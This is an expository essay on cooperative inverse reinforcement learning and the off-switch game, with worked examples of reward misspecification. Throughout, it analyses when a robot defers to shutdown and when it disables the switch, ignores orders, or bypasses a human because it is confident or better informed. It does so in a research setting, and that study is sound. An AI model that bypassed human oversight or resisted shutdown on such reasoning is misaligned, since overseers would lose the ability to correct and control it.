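# Reward misspecification in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

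## The cooperative game and where its reward model can be wrong

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that serves a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. The machine infers the person's goal by watching what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of giving a machine an objective that matches those of the people around it. Researchers still use the model, which later work also calls an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents it as an alternative to the usual ways of training AI assistants, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) studies a version in which the person and the machine interact repeatedly.

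In this model, the designers give the machine a description of what the goal could be rather than the goal itself, and that description can be wrong.

### Badly stated objectives

The worry behind CIRL predates the field, appearing in Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener considered machines that act too fast and irrevocably for anyone to intervene once they have started. With such machines, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from the country's actual goals, the machine may win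 on points in a way that destroys the country.

Russell and Norvig (2010), in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, give a household example. If designers score a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, it can maximise its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. A better score would give a point for each clean square at each moment, and Russell and Norvig generally advise measuring what one wants in the world rather than how one thinks the machine should behave. But a machine that does a mediocre job all day and one that cleans energetically between long breaks can earn the same average, so even the better score doesn't settle which is preferable. Dirt collected and bottles produced are both proxy rewards, which stand in for the true reward but leave out or distort part of it.

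Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines that find the right purpose as they go along, instead of giving them a specific purpose.

### Learning a reward from behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers write the reward function and the machine searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, as defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000).

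More than one reward can usually explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Ramachandran and Amir deal with this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by inferring a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. The machine combines a prior, its belief before it has seen any evidence, with the evidence of the person's actions to get a posterior.

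Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in running IRL on people and having the machine adopt the inferred reward as its own. A machine that watches its owner in the morning will infer a desire for coffee, and would then pursue coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the machine the fixed objective of maximising reward *for the human*. The deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if unobserved, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is, and lets the pupil try. To allow for this kind of teaching, they modelled the problem as a cooperative game.

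### The definition of a CIRL game

A CIRL game has two players, a human H and a robot R, where "robot" stands for any AI system. These are its parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to H and to R.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. A reward parameter θ is whatever fixes which reward function H has. It can be a number, a list of weights or the name of a recipe.
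- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the parameterised reward function, a formula that turns a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ into a reward.
- P₀(s₀, θ), a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters. This contains R's prior.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only H observes θ. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward. R's policy takes only the history of states and actions as input, so R never observes the rewards it receives. Apart from any information in the starting state, H's actions are therefore R's only evidence about θ.

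*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) illustrates this with cooking. H wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) and cannot say which. Here θ is the recipe. Both players score 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise. If H reaches for the tomatoes, R can start on the soup. Because the players share the payoff, H has an incentive to make the choice obvious and R has an incentive to pay attention, even though no rule requires H to teach or R to learn.

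Economists study a similar situation, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee. The employee has their own desires, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot has none. They attribute misalignment entirely to what R doesn't know about the reward, which is correct only if R is right about everything else.

### R's belief, and what R does with it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that one can rewrite any CIRL game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem for a single agent who cannot see the whole state. The hidden part is θ, the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. It follows that there is an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state of the world, R's belief about θ, and, for H, θ itself. R doesn't need to remember the history of actions, provided it updated its belief along the way.

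A complaint or an order from H affects R's decisions only by changing the state of the world or R's belief about θ. The argument that an uncertain robot will let a human switch it off builds on this.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also shows what R should do once H has stopped acting. It treats apprenticeship as a CIRL game with a learning phase, in which the players take turns, and a deployment phase, in which R works alone. R gets no more evidence during deployment, so its belief b(θ) stays fixed. The expected reward of an action is then the sum of b(θ) · r(s, a; θ) over all θ. This weighted average of the candidate reward functions is itself a fixed reward function, and R's best policy is the one that maximises it. When the reward is linear in θ, the average reward equals the reward at the mean θ, so R can act as though θ equalled its mean.

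In such a linear game, a robot that is certain of some value of θ will therefore act the same in deployment as a robot that is unsure but whose belief has that value as its mean. Uncertainty changes what R does only while R can still learn about θ.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work this through with office supplies. H and R make paperclips and staples, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight H puts on paperclips. If p is the number of paperclips and q the number of staples, the reward is

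r = θp + (1 − θ)q.

H goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. R then acts alone and can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. R's prior over θ is uniform from 0 to 1. Suppose R knows that H makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is above 2/3.

When H makes two staples, R rules out every θ of 1/3 or more, so its posterior is uniform on 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At θ = 1/6, the 90 staples are worth 5/6 × 90 = 75, the mixed batch of 50 each is worth 50, and the 90 paperclips are worth 15, so R makes the staples. If H's θ is 1/6, H gets 75. Without seeing H's choice, R would have used its prior mean of 1/2 and made the mixed batch, which is worth 50 whatever H's θ is.

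The same example shows why H might not act "naturally". An H with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to this H and one of each is worth 1, so an H who ignored R would make two staples. If R expected this behaviour, it would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If H instead makes one of each, H gives up 0.02 but R makes the mixed batch, worth 50. In the optimal solution, H makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an H who ignored R would do so only at θ = 1/2.

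Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in simulation. H steered a path across a grid, and then R had to collect reward on its own. Over 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, R estimated the reward better and got better results when H chose paths to teach than when H chose them only to collect reward. They warn designers that an H who teaches departs from what a standard IRL system assumes about people.

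Suppose someone programs R's reward formula with the scale backwards, so that R uses (1 − θ)p + θq, and everything else stays the same. H still makes two staples, and R's belief still becomes uniform on 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. But R's formula now puts a weight of 5/6 on paperclips, so R makes 90 of them and expects a reward of 75, while H gets 15.

That is the worst of R's three options and gives H only a fifth of what was possible. The loss is still partial, since H ends up with 90 paperclips that have some use, because R can't do anything in this game that H would want to undo. How dangerous a wrong reward model is depends heavily on whether that holds outside the example.

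### Where an error can enter

The backwards scale is a slightly odd error in the parameterised reward function, because R can still express H's true reward, at θ = 5/6 instead of 1/6. The harm comes from a mismatch between the formula R acts on and the rule R uses to interpret H. If both were reversed, R would take two staples as a sign of a *high* θ, apply the backwards formula, and make 90 staples after all.

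Other errors in the formula cannot be remedied in this way. Suppose H can use only 40 items of each kind and the rest are worthless, as in a small version of Wiener's bottle factory. For an H with θ = 1/6, the 90 staples are now worth 33.3 and the mixed batch is worth 40. R's formula has no term for a limit, so no value of θ can express this reward, and R makes the 90 staples. This is reward misspecification in the strict sense, because the true reward is not among those R can consider. H's two staples could not have revealed the limit either. An H who understood R's mistake could lead R to the mixed batch by making one of each, but only by breaking the rule R expects H to follow.

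The formula can be right while the set of θ is too narrow. Suppose the designers assume that nobody prefers staples and let R consider only θ from 1/2 to 1. R can then account for H making two staples only if it allows for mistakes, so suppose it also assumes that H occasionally picks an action at random. Two staples are equally unlikely under every θ in R's set, so R's belief doesn't change. Its mean stays at 3/4, and R makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 15 to our H.

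A wrong prior does less harm if it leaves the truth possible. Let R's prior give one chance in a thousand to θ below 1/3 and the rest to θ above 2/3, and let R assume that H picks at random 1% of the time. After H makes two staples, R puts about 23% on the low range and still makes paperclips. If H had another turn and made two more staples, that figure would rise to about 99% and R would switch. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, groups an incorrect prior with an incorrect reward formula and argues that the posterior will not converge on the true value in either case. That is right for a prior that gives the truth no weight, but it seems too strong for one that gives it some weight but too little, so long as H keeps acting and R interprets the actions properly.

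R interprets H's actions using a human model, an assumption about how those actions depend on H's reward. Suppose H makes the two paperclips because H expects R to make many staples. If R assumes the rule from the example, it will conclude that H strongly prefers paperclips. Malik and colleagues point out that the original solution to a CIRL game is optimal only if H is perfectly rational, which people are not. They show how to use other assumptions, as long as H's choices depend on the expected value of each action. The most common alternative is a noisily rational H, who usually chooses the better action but makes some errors. A number β measures the noise, with β = 0 for an H who makes no errors (Malik and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which a higher β means a more rational H). These models may still fit human behaviour poorly. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement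 Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications.

R can also be wrong about which actions were available to H. Suppose H had run out of wire for paperclips, so making two staples was its only option. R should then have learned nothing from that choice. If this H has θ = 5/6, R makes 90 staples worth 15, whereas keeping its prior would have led it to make the mixed batch worth 50. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*.

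The list isn't complete, since Carey adds a wrong discount rate. The categories also overlap. If a robot had the correct formula but took staples as a sign of loving paperclips, it would behave just like the robot with the backwards scale, so we can't always tell from behaviour whether the reward formula or the human model is wrong.

### Being uncertain and being wrong

After H makes two staples, the correctly built robot and the robot with the backwards scale have the same belief. Both place θ somewhere between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, and expect a reward of 75. R is uncertain about the value of θ but treats the formula as certain.

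Designers who foresee a particular mistake can turn it into ordinary uncertainty. They can give R a second unknown, the direction of the scale, with even odds on each direction, and keep the rule for interpreting H unchanged. The average of the two formulas is then 1/2 for every item, whatever θ is, so R makes the mixed batch and H gets 50. This is more than 15 but less than 75, because R cannot use what H showed it until the direction is known.

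The 40-item limit would still be missing from the model, because nobody thought to include it. Carey argues that covering every such case would require R to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. His own example is a game in which a sign error in the reward formula leaves R with no reason to obey a shutdown order.

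## The case that uncertainty about the reward makes a system accept correction

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and has no incentive to prevent them. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to make a system corrigible by adjusting its existing goal, but at best they got a machine that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

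*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on CIRL to seek a better approach than indifference. In its proposal, R treats H's use of the switch as evidence about H's reward. R learns nothing about what H wants if lightning cuts the power, but if H cuts it, R learns that H thought its plan was bad. A robot that serves H should then prefer to be stopped.

### The off-switch game

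The off-switch game is a very small CIRL game. R has a single action in mind. Let U be the value of that action to H, on a scale where R being off counts as 0. H knows U, while R has only a belief about it, so U plays the part of the reward parameter θ. R moves first and has three options:

- Act. R bypasses H, for instance by disabling the switch, and both players receive U.
- Switch itself off. Both receive 0.
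- Defer. R tells H what it wants to do and waits. H either approves, and both receive U, or switches R off, and both receive 0.

Write π(U) for the probability that H approves an action worth U, and E for an average over R's belief. If R defers, it expects E[π(U)U]. If R leaves H out of it, the best it can do is act when E[U] is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max{E[U], 0}. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference:

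Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the same result as subtracting each of them separately and keeping the smaller answer. So we can also write

Δ = min{ E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)U] }.

The expression on the left is what R gains by deferring instead of acting. It covers only the cases in which H says no, and a refusal is a gain when U is negative. The expression on the right is what R gains by deferring instead of switching itself off.

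### Why R defers to a rational human

A rational H approves the action when U is at least 0 and refuses when U is negative. Deferring therefore improves on acting only when H stops a bad action, so the expected gain is the probability that the action is bad times the average harm it would do if it is bad. Deferring improves on switching off only when H allows a good action. Neither gain can be negative, so Δ is at least 0. If R thinks the action could be either good or bad, both gains are positive, so Δ is positive and deferring is better than R's other options. R also has no reason to switch itself off, whereas the earlier work on indifference could not rule out such a reason.

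Deferring to a rational H gives R the larger of U and 0. Acting gives U and switching off gives 0, so deferring does at least as well as either for every value of U, not just on average.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). R is a personal assistant that could book H into an expensive hotel. It believes the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to H, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If R asks, there is a 60% chance that H approves, and approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Δ is therefore 18 − 10 = 8. Δ can also be calculated from the bad bookings that asking prevents. These have a 40% chance of occurring and are worth −20 to H on average, so preventing them is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8.

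Suppose instead that the range runs from −10 to 90, so that R is 90% sure H wants the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. Δ has shrunk to 0.5, but R still defers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the decision-theory theorem that free information never has negative expected value. It also fits CIRL's deployment phase, where R can replace its belief with an average because it has nothing left to learn, whereas R can still learn something as long as H can reach the switch.

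The incentive to defer disappears if H's answer is independent of U. If H decides about the hotel by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 5 and booking is worth 10. With any such random answer, the value of deferring lies between 0 and E[U], so deferring can't be worth more than the larger of the two.

The incentive to defer also disappears if R is certain of the reward, and R then defers only if H never makes mistakes. Suppose R is sure the booking is worth exactly 10. If H is rational, Δ is 0 and R has no preference. If there is a 5% chance that H refuses by mistake, deferring is worth 9.5, so R books without asking.

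### A human who makes mistakes

People make mistakes, and sometimes R should take that into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The toddler can't judge whether the car is driving badly, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

Their model of an imperfect H is the noisily rational one, with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

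At β = 10, H approves an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and one worth 30 about 95% of the time. So H errs mostly when little is at stake. They also assume that R's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to defer is then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

C is the event that H corrects R by overruling what R would have done on its own. If μ is positive, R would have acted, so a correction is H switching it off. If μ is negative, a correction is H telling it to go ahead. The term |μ|Pr(C) is what R would expect to lose if corrections were just as frequent but came at random.

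The other term is what R gains because corrections are not random. The slope π′ measures how quickly H's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and E[π′] averages that slope over R's belief. A larger slope means that H's answer depends more on how good the action is. The variance σ² measures how unsure R is, and so how much a good answer helps it. If E[π′] is negative, meaning H tends to approve worse actions more readily, R never has an incentive to defer.

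The formula follows from a standard fact about normal distributions: E[U·f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)] for any smooth function f. Setting f = π gives the value of deferring as μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, R's alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting this leaves σ²E[π′] − μE[1 − π], where E[1 − π] is the probability that H says no. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, which leaves σ²E[π′] + μE[π]. This also has the form of the theorem.

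With μ = 10, β = 10 and σ = 30, the gain from good corrections is about 9.9 and the loss from bad ones is about 3.9, so Δ is about 6 and R asks. If σ is 5 instead, the gain is about 0.5 and the loss is about 2.8, so Δ is about −2.3 and R goes ahead without asking. H's reliability and R's best guess are the same in both cases, and only R's certainty about that guess differs.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

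Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise against building R to be as unsure as possible about what H wants, because if R knew nothing about H's preferences, it could not tell which action is worth proposing.

In a simulation that tested this, a designer built R for unknown customers. Each customer gave R a noisy hint about U, and the designer could make R trust the hint too much or too little. The average payoff was highest when R's uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making R more uncertain than that raised Δ but eventually lowered the payoff, which fell faster when R had more actions to choose from.

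They therefore advise designers to represent the uncertainty accurately, warning that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In the example above, if the evidence supports σ = 30 but R believes σ = 5, R is overconfident. It acts on its own and gets 10 on average, whereas deferring would have been worth about 16. R doesn't detect the loss, because it calculates that deferring would have been worse.

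### What obedience costs

If H makes mistakes, a robot that always obeys will act on them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out how much reward this loses. In the paper's model, H gives R an order in each round, and R can follow it or do something else. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the action. H knows the weights, and R learns about them from the orders.

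"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that always obeys with one that learns from the human's orders and takes the best action according to its posterior mean of the human's reward parameters. It proves that the learning robot expects at least as much reward in every round, because it can always follow the order and departs from it only when it expects something better. The two robots behave identically if and only if the human is rational.

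The more mistakes the human H makes, the more the learning robot R eventually gains over an obedient one. R also takes longer to reach that advantage, because an H who makes more mistakes gives noisier evidence. In simulations, R obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed an order only when that order was the best one.

The off-switch game gives R a reason to defer to H while it is unsure about the reward, but learning is supposed to reduce that uncertainty. If H makes mistakes, an R that learns successfully gradually loses its reason to accept orders it thinks are wrong, which is good for H if R is right.

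The theorem assumes that R has the correct reward formula and the correct model of how H errs, and that each round is independent of the others. Milli and colleagues call their analysis naive because a robot's model of human preferences is almost certain to be wrong. They find that a robot with missing reward features can do worse than an obedient one.

### How reliable H's answers have to be

The bell curve and the noise formula are simplifying assumptions that make the mathematics easy. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow R to have any belief about U. They reduce R's decision to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probabilities that H decides correctly in each case. R prefers deferring to acting if the harm it expects H to prevent is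 greater than the benefit it expects H to block.

In the hotel example with the range −40 to 60, the good bookings contribute 0.6 × 30 = 18 to R's expectation and the bad ones take away 0.4 × 20 = 8. If H gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad, deferring is worth

18(1 − ε) − 8ε.

The expected value of asking is more than 10, so R would still ask, as long as H's error rate ε is below 8/26, or about 31%. With the range −10 to 90, the corresponding contributions are 40.5 and 0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

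Wängberg and colleagues present the result as covering any kind of irrationality, which seems too strong. Their formula multiplies H's average reliability by the average value of the action, which is correct only if H is equally reliable whatever the stakes. Suppose a good action is worth either 1 or 59, with equal probability, and H always approves the 59 but approves the 1 only half the time. H is right 75% of the time and the average value is 30, so by the formula H's approvals are worth 22.5, but their actual value is 29.75. If H errs mostly when little is at stake, the formula underestimates the value of deferring.

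Neth uses the 1.2% threshold to argue that the off-switch result gives no guarantee. H's answer might mislead R because R mishears it, or because H is lying or doesn't know what H really wants. If R puts the chance of this above 1.2%, it books the hotel without asking. One could assume a lower chance, but for any chance above zero, a confident enough belief would still make R skip the question.

One reply is that R is right to go ahead when H's answers are unreliable and R has good reasons for its view, just as we want the car to ignore the toddler. Neth accepts this for a robot with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was attractive because R would defer even if designers hadn't written down H's preferences correctly. Once H can mislead R, whether R defers depends on its prior, and a correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to write down as a correct reward.

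I think this objection shows that "guarantee" is too strong, but it is less of a problem for the original claim, which was only that R defers to an H who isn't too irrational.

The stakes matter as well. Neth imagines a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and points out that even one such failure to ask could be irreversible. Whether R asks here depends on whether it recognizes the danger. Suppose R thinks an action is worth 45 but gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to a disaster worth −10,000. The expected value of acting is then about 35, and R will still defer to an H who gives the wrong answer up to 18% of the time. A robot that considers a small chance of disaster is therefore quite willing to ask, so the worry is about a robot whose belief gives the disaster no weight.

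### Listening and deferring

Neth's second objection concerns how R makes decisions. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never has negative expected value assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes or use imprecise probabilities, and agents who follow them sometimes turn down free information. An agent that doubts its own updating may also turn it down. Such doubts would be reasonable, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general.

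This objection applies to a robot that hears H's answer and then decides for itself whether to act. It has less force if H's answer takes effect automatically, because H then either lets the action go ahead or stops it, and R doesn't have to update anything. With a rational H, deferring is also at least as good as the alternatives whatever U is, so even a very cautious decision rule gives R no reason to avoid deferring.

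Neth describes another problem with such a robot. If H's answers are wrong 2% of the time, the robot that is 90% sure about the hotel will listen to H, since listening doesn't lower its expected reward, but it will book the hotel whatever H says. H therefore has no control over the robot, even though it is willing to learn from H.

### Learning from H's choices first

In the off-switch game, R starts with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier stage in which R forms this belief from H's choices. H sends R a set of choices, for instance between risottos with different amounts of butter. R uses them to estimate how much H likes each amount, then decides whether to make a new recipe, leave things as they are, or defer. H's choices are noisy, so H sometimes picks the worse of two similar recipes.

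The earlier results still hold. If H is rational, R never does better by avoiding H. If H makes mistakes, deferring is never optimal when R is certain. When R is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on how large the mistakes and the uncertainty are. Uncertainty is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for R to defer to a fallible human.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which R learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of H's preferences never deferred, as the proof requires. Robots that kept a probability distribution deferred in some runs, even when they computed the distribution only approximately. They conclude that designers shouldn't build R around a model that gives no measure of its own uncertainty, such as a standard neural network.

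Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), identifies a way for R to underrate H. Sometimes H cannot rank two options, perhaps because each is better in a different respect. If R forces H to choose, H may pick one today and the other tomorrow. R will take this for irrationality, and the more irrational H seems, the less reason R has to defer. They propose letting H's preferences be incomplete, so that R doesn't assume H can rank every pair of options.

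Asking can also take time or attention. If that loss is worth more than 8, the robot in the original hotel example will book without asking. For the more confident robot, a loss of 0.5 is enough. Benavoli and colleagues prove that with any such loss, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational H. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) list three assumptions that the off-switch result needs: free feedback, a rational human, and a game played only once. They show that small changes to these can make R incorrigible. They also find a class of "near-corrigible" behaviour that may still protect against the most catastrophic outcomes, and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

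### When R knows things that H doesn't

So far we have assumed that H knows everything relevant about the action. That's unlikely with a capable system, which may have read documents or run tests that H hasn't seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player private information and finds that R may act without deferring to H, even when H is perfectly rational.

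In their main example, H wants to delete some files and R has obtained code to do it. H knows which version of the operating system is running and R doesn't. R knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one and H doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| H's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
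| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If R always asks, H cannot tell which kind of code it is. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so H refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so H approves. The overall average payoff when R always asks is therefore 1.

R can do better by asking H only about new code and running old code without asking. H still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The four payoffs are now +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 7/4. This is the best the players can do, and it requires R to bypass H half the time.

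If R could tell H which kind of code it had and always asked, H could make the right choice in every case and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is optimal if R can pass on everything it has observed. The same is true if H already knows everything R knows. If R knows everything H knows, R never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, changes that look like improvements can make R defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if H knows only the first digit of the version number, R always asks. If H knows the full number, the best plan is for R to run one kind of code without asking and to ask only about the other kind. H can then infer from being asked which kind of code it is, and use the full version number to decide whether to run it. Giving R less information can also make it defer less often, as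 can letting R send H one more message if R still can't report everything.

In these examples, R bypasses H for H's benefit, and it is right to do so because both players know all the payoffs in the table. The examples therefore show that a well-built robot does not always leave the switch alone, so we can't use that behaviour to recognise one.

### Assumptions outside the game

The off-switch game has one robot making one decision. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond examine whether deference survives with several robots. It may not, because a robot that waits for approval may lose out to a rival system that acts first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

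*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty. The off-switch result assumes a robot that is already trying to maximise H's reward, and how to build one is an open problem. Uncertainty also doesn't help unless R's belief is about the right quantity. Every calculation above assumes that U is what the action is really worth to H and that R's belief does not rule out the true value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

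## The case that a wrong reward model removes the reason to accept correction

The off-switch result applies to a robot whose beliefs about the reward are sound, but people mostly want an off switch for robots that have gone wrong. Carey therefore built a small game in which the designers make a mistake in the reward formula, and one wrong sign leaves the robot with no reason to obey an order to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, presents it in *New paper: "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework"* as a response to the off-switch game, whose assurances depend on the system being free of errors.

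### A game in which R can have the wrong formula

Carey adapts the model of orders that Milli and colleagues used to study obedience, the supervision POMDP. In the original, R has H's reward formula and lacks only θ. In Carey's version, which he calls a supervision POMDP with imperfection, R may have a different formula. It has these parts:

- S, the set of states of the world. The game ends when it reaches a terminal state, and one of the terminal states is the off state.
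- The button states, a subset of S in which R can take a shutdown action that leads to the off state. H can recommend shutdown only in these states.
- A, the set of actions, and T, the probabilities of moving from one state to another.
- Θ, the set of reward parameters.
- r_H(s, a; θ), H's parameterised reward function.
- P₀, a probability distribution from which the game draws both θ and r_R, the parameterised reward function that R uses.

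H's rewards always come from r_H. R picks the action with the highest expected reward under r_R and its posterior over θ, and it doesn't account for the possibility that r_R is wrong.

R assumes that H recommends the best available action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one at random, where 0 < ε < 0.01. R uses only r_R to judge which action is best, so if r_R is wrong, R also misinterprets H's orders.

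In all of Carey's games, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Independently of θ, R has the correct formula 90% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time. For each game, Carey asks whether H has any policy with an average reward above zero, the reward H would get if R went straight to the off state.

### The first game

In the first game, which has no shutdown button, R chooses between two actions, a and a′. Action a′ gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Action a leads to a second state in which every action gives a reward of 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. H therefore wants R to choose a when θ is 0 and a′ when θ is 1.

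The faulty formula has a plus sign in place of the minus sign. A robot using it believes that the reward for *a* is 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

With the correct formula, R does what H wants. Suppose ε is 0.01, the limit of Carey's range. If H recommends a′, R becomes 99.5% sure that θ is 1 and expects to lose almost 50 by taking a. If H recommends a, R becomes 99.5% sure that θ is 0 and expects 1.74 from a, which is better than 1. The faulty robot takes action a regardless of what H recommends, since the rewards it expects from a in the two cases, 2 and 54, are both more than 1.

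If H always recommends the better action, there are four cases:

| R's formula | θ | Probability | H recommends | R does | H's reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.45 | a | a | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.45 | a′ | a′ | 1 | 0.45 |
| Faulty | 0 | 0.05 | a | a | 2 | 0.10 |
| Faulty | 1 | 0.05 | a′ | a | −50 | −2.50 |

The last column adds up to −1.05. H can't improve on this by giving different orders, because the correct robots already earn the most they can and the faulty ones ignore H's orders. On average, H would be better off without the robot, even though nine robots in ten work perfectly.

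How rare would the fault have to be for the robot to be worth having? Correct robots earn 1.5 on average and faulty ones lose 24. If a fraction f of robots is faulty, the average is

1.5(1 − f) − 24f = 1.5 − 25.5f.

This reaches zero at f = 1/17, or about 5.9%. A robot that always takes a′ would earn 1 without learning anything about H, and the learning robot earns more than that only if f is below about 2%. A robot that did as H recommended would earn 1.5 whichever formula it had.

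### Why the faulty robot learns nothing from the order

Suppose θ is 1 and H recommends a′. The faulty robot considers what H would have recommended under each value of θ. If θ is 0, it thinks that a pays 2, so H should have recommended a. If θ is 1, it thinks that a pays 54, so H should again have recommended a. Either way, a′ looks like a mistake. With two actions to choose from, a random pick lands on a′ half the time, so the probability of this mistake is ε/2, or 0.005, under both values. By Bayes' rule,

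P(θ = 1 | H recommends a′) = (0.5 × 0.005) / (0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.005) = 0.5.

This was R's belief before H gave the order. R still expects 28 from a, the average of 2 and 54, and goes ahead. (The argument needs some noise. If ε were 0, R would have given the order no chance of happening, and Bayes' rule would have no answer.)

The faulty robot would still take a if we replaced Carey's simple model of mistakes, in which H is as likely to slip when 53 is at stake as when 1 is, with the noisily rational model from the off-switch game, in which large mistakes are rarer than small ones. With β = 1, an H choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1 would recommend the worse one about 27% of the time, while an H choosing between 54 and 1 would almost never do so. The robot would therefore conclude from a′ that θ is almost certainly 0, when θ is actually 1. This would lower its estimate of a's value from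 28 to 2, which is still more than 1, so it would take a.

No belief about θ can bring the faulty robot's estimate of a below 2, so the outcome does not depend on the equal probabilities used in the calculation. Carey notes in the 2018 version of his paper that the robot takes the same path whatever it believes about θ and whatever information H's orders might contain.

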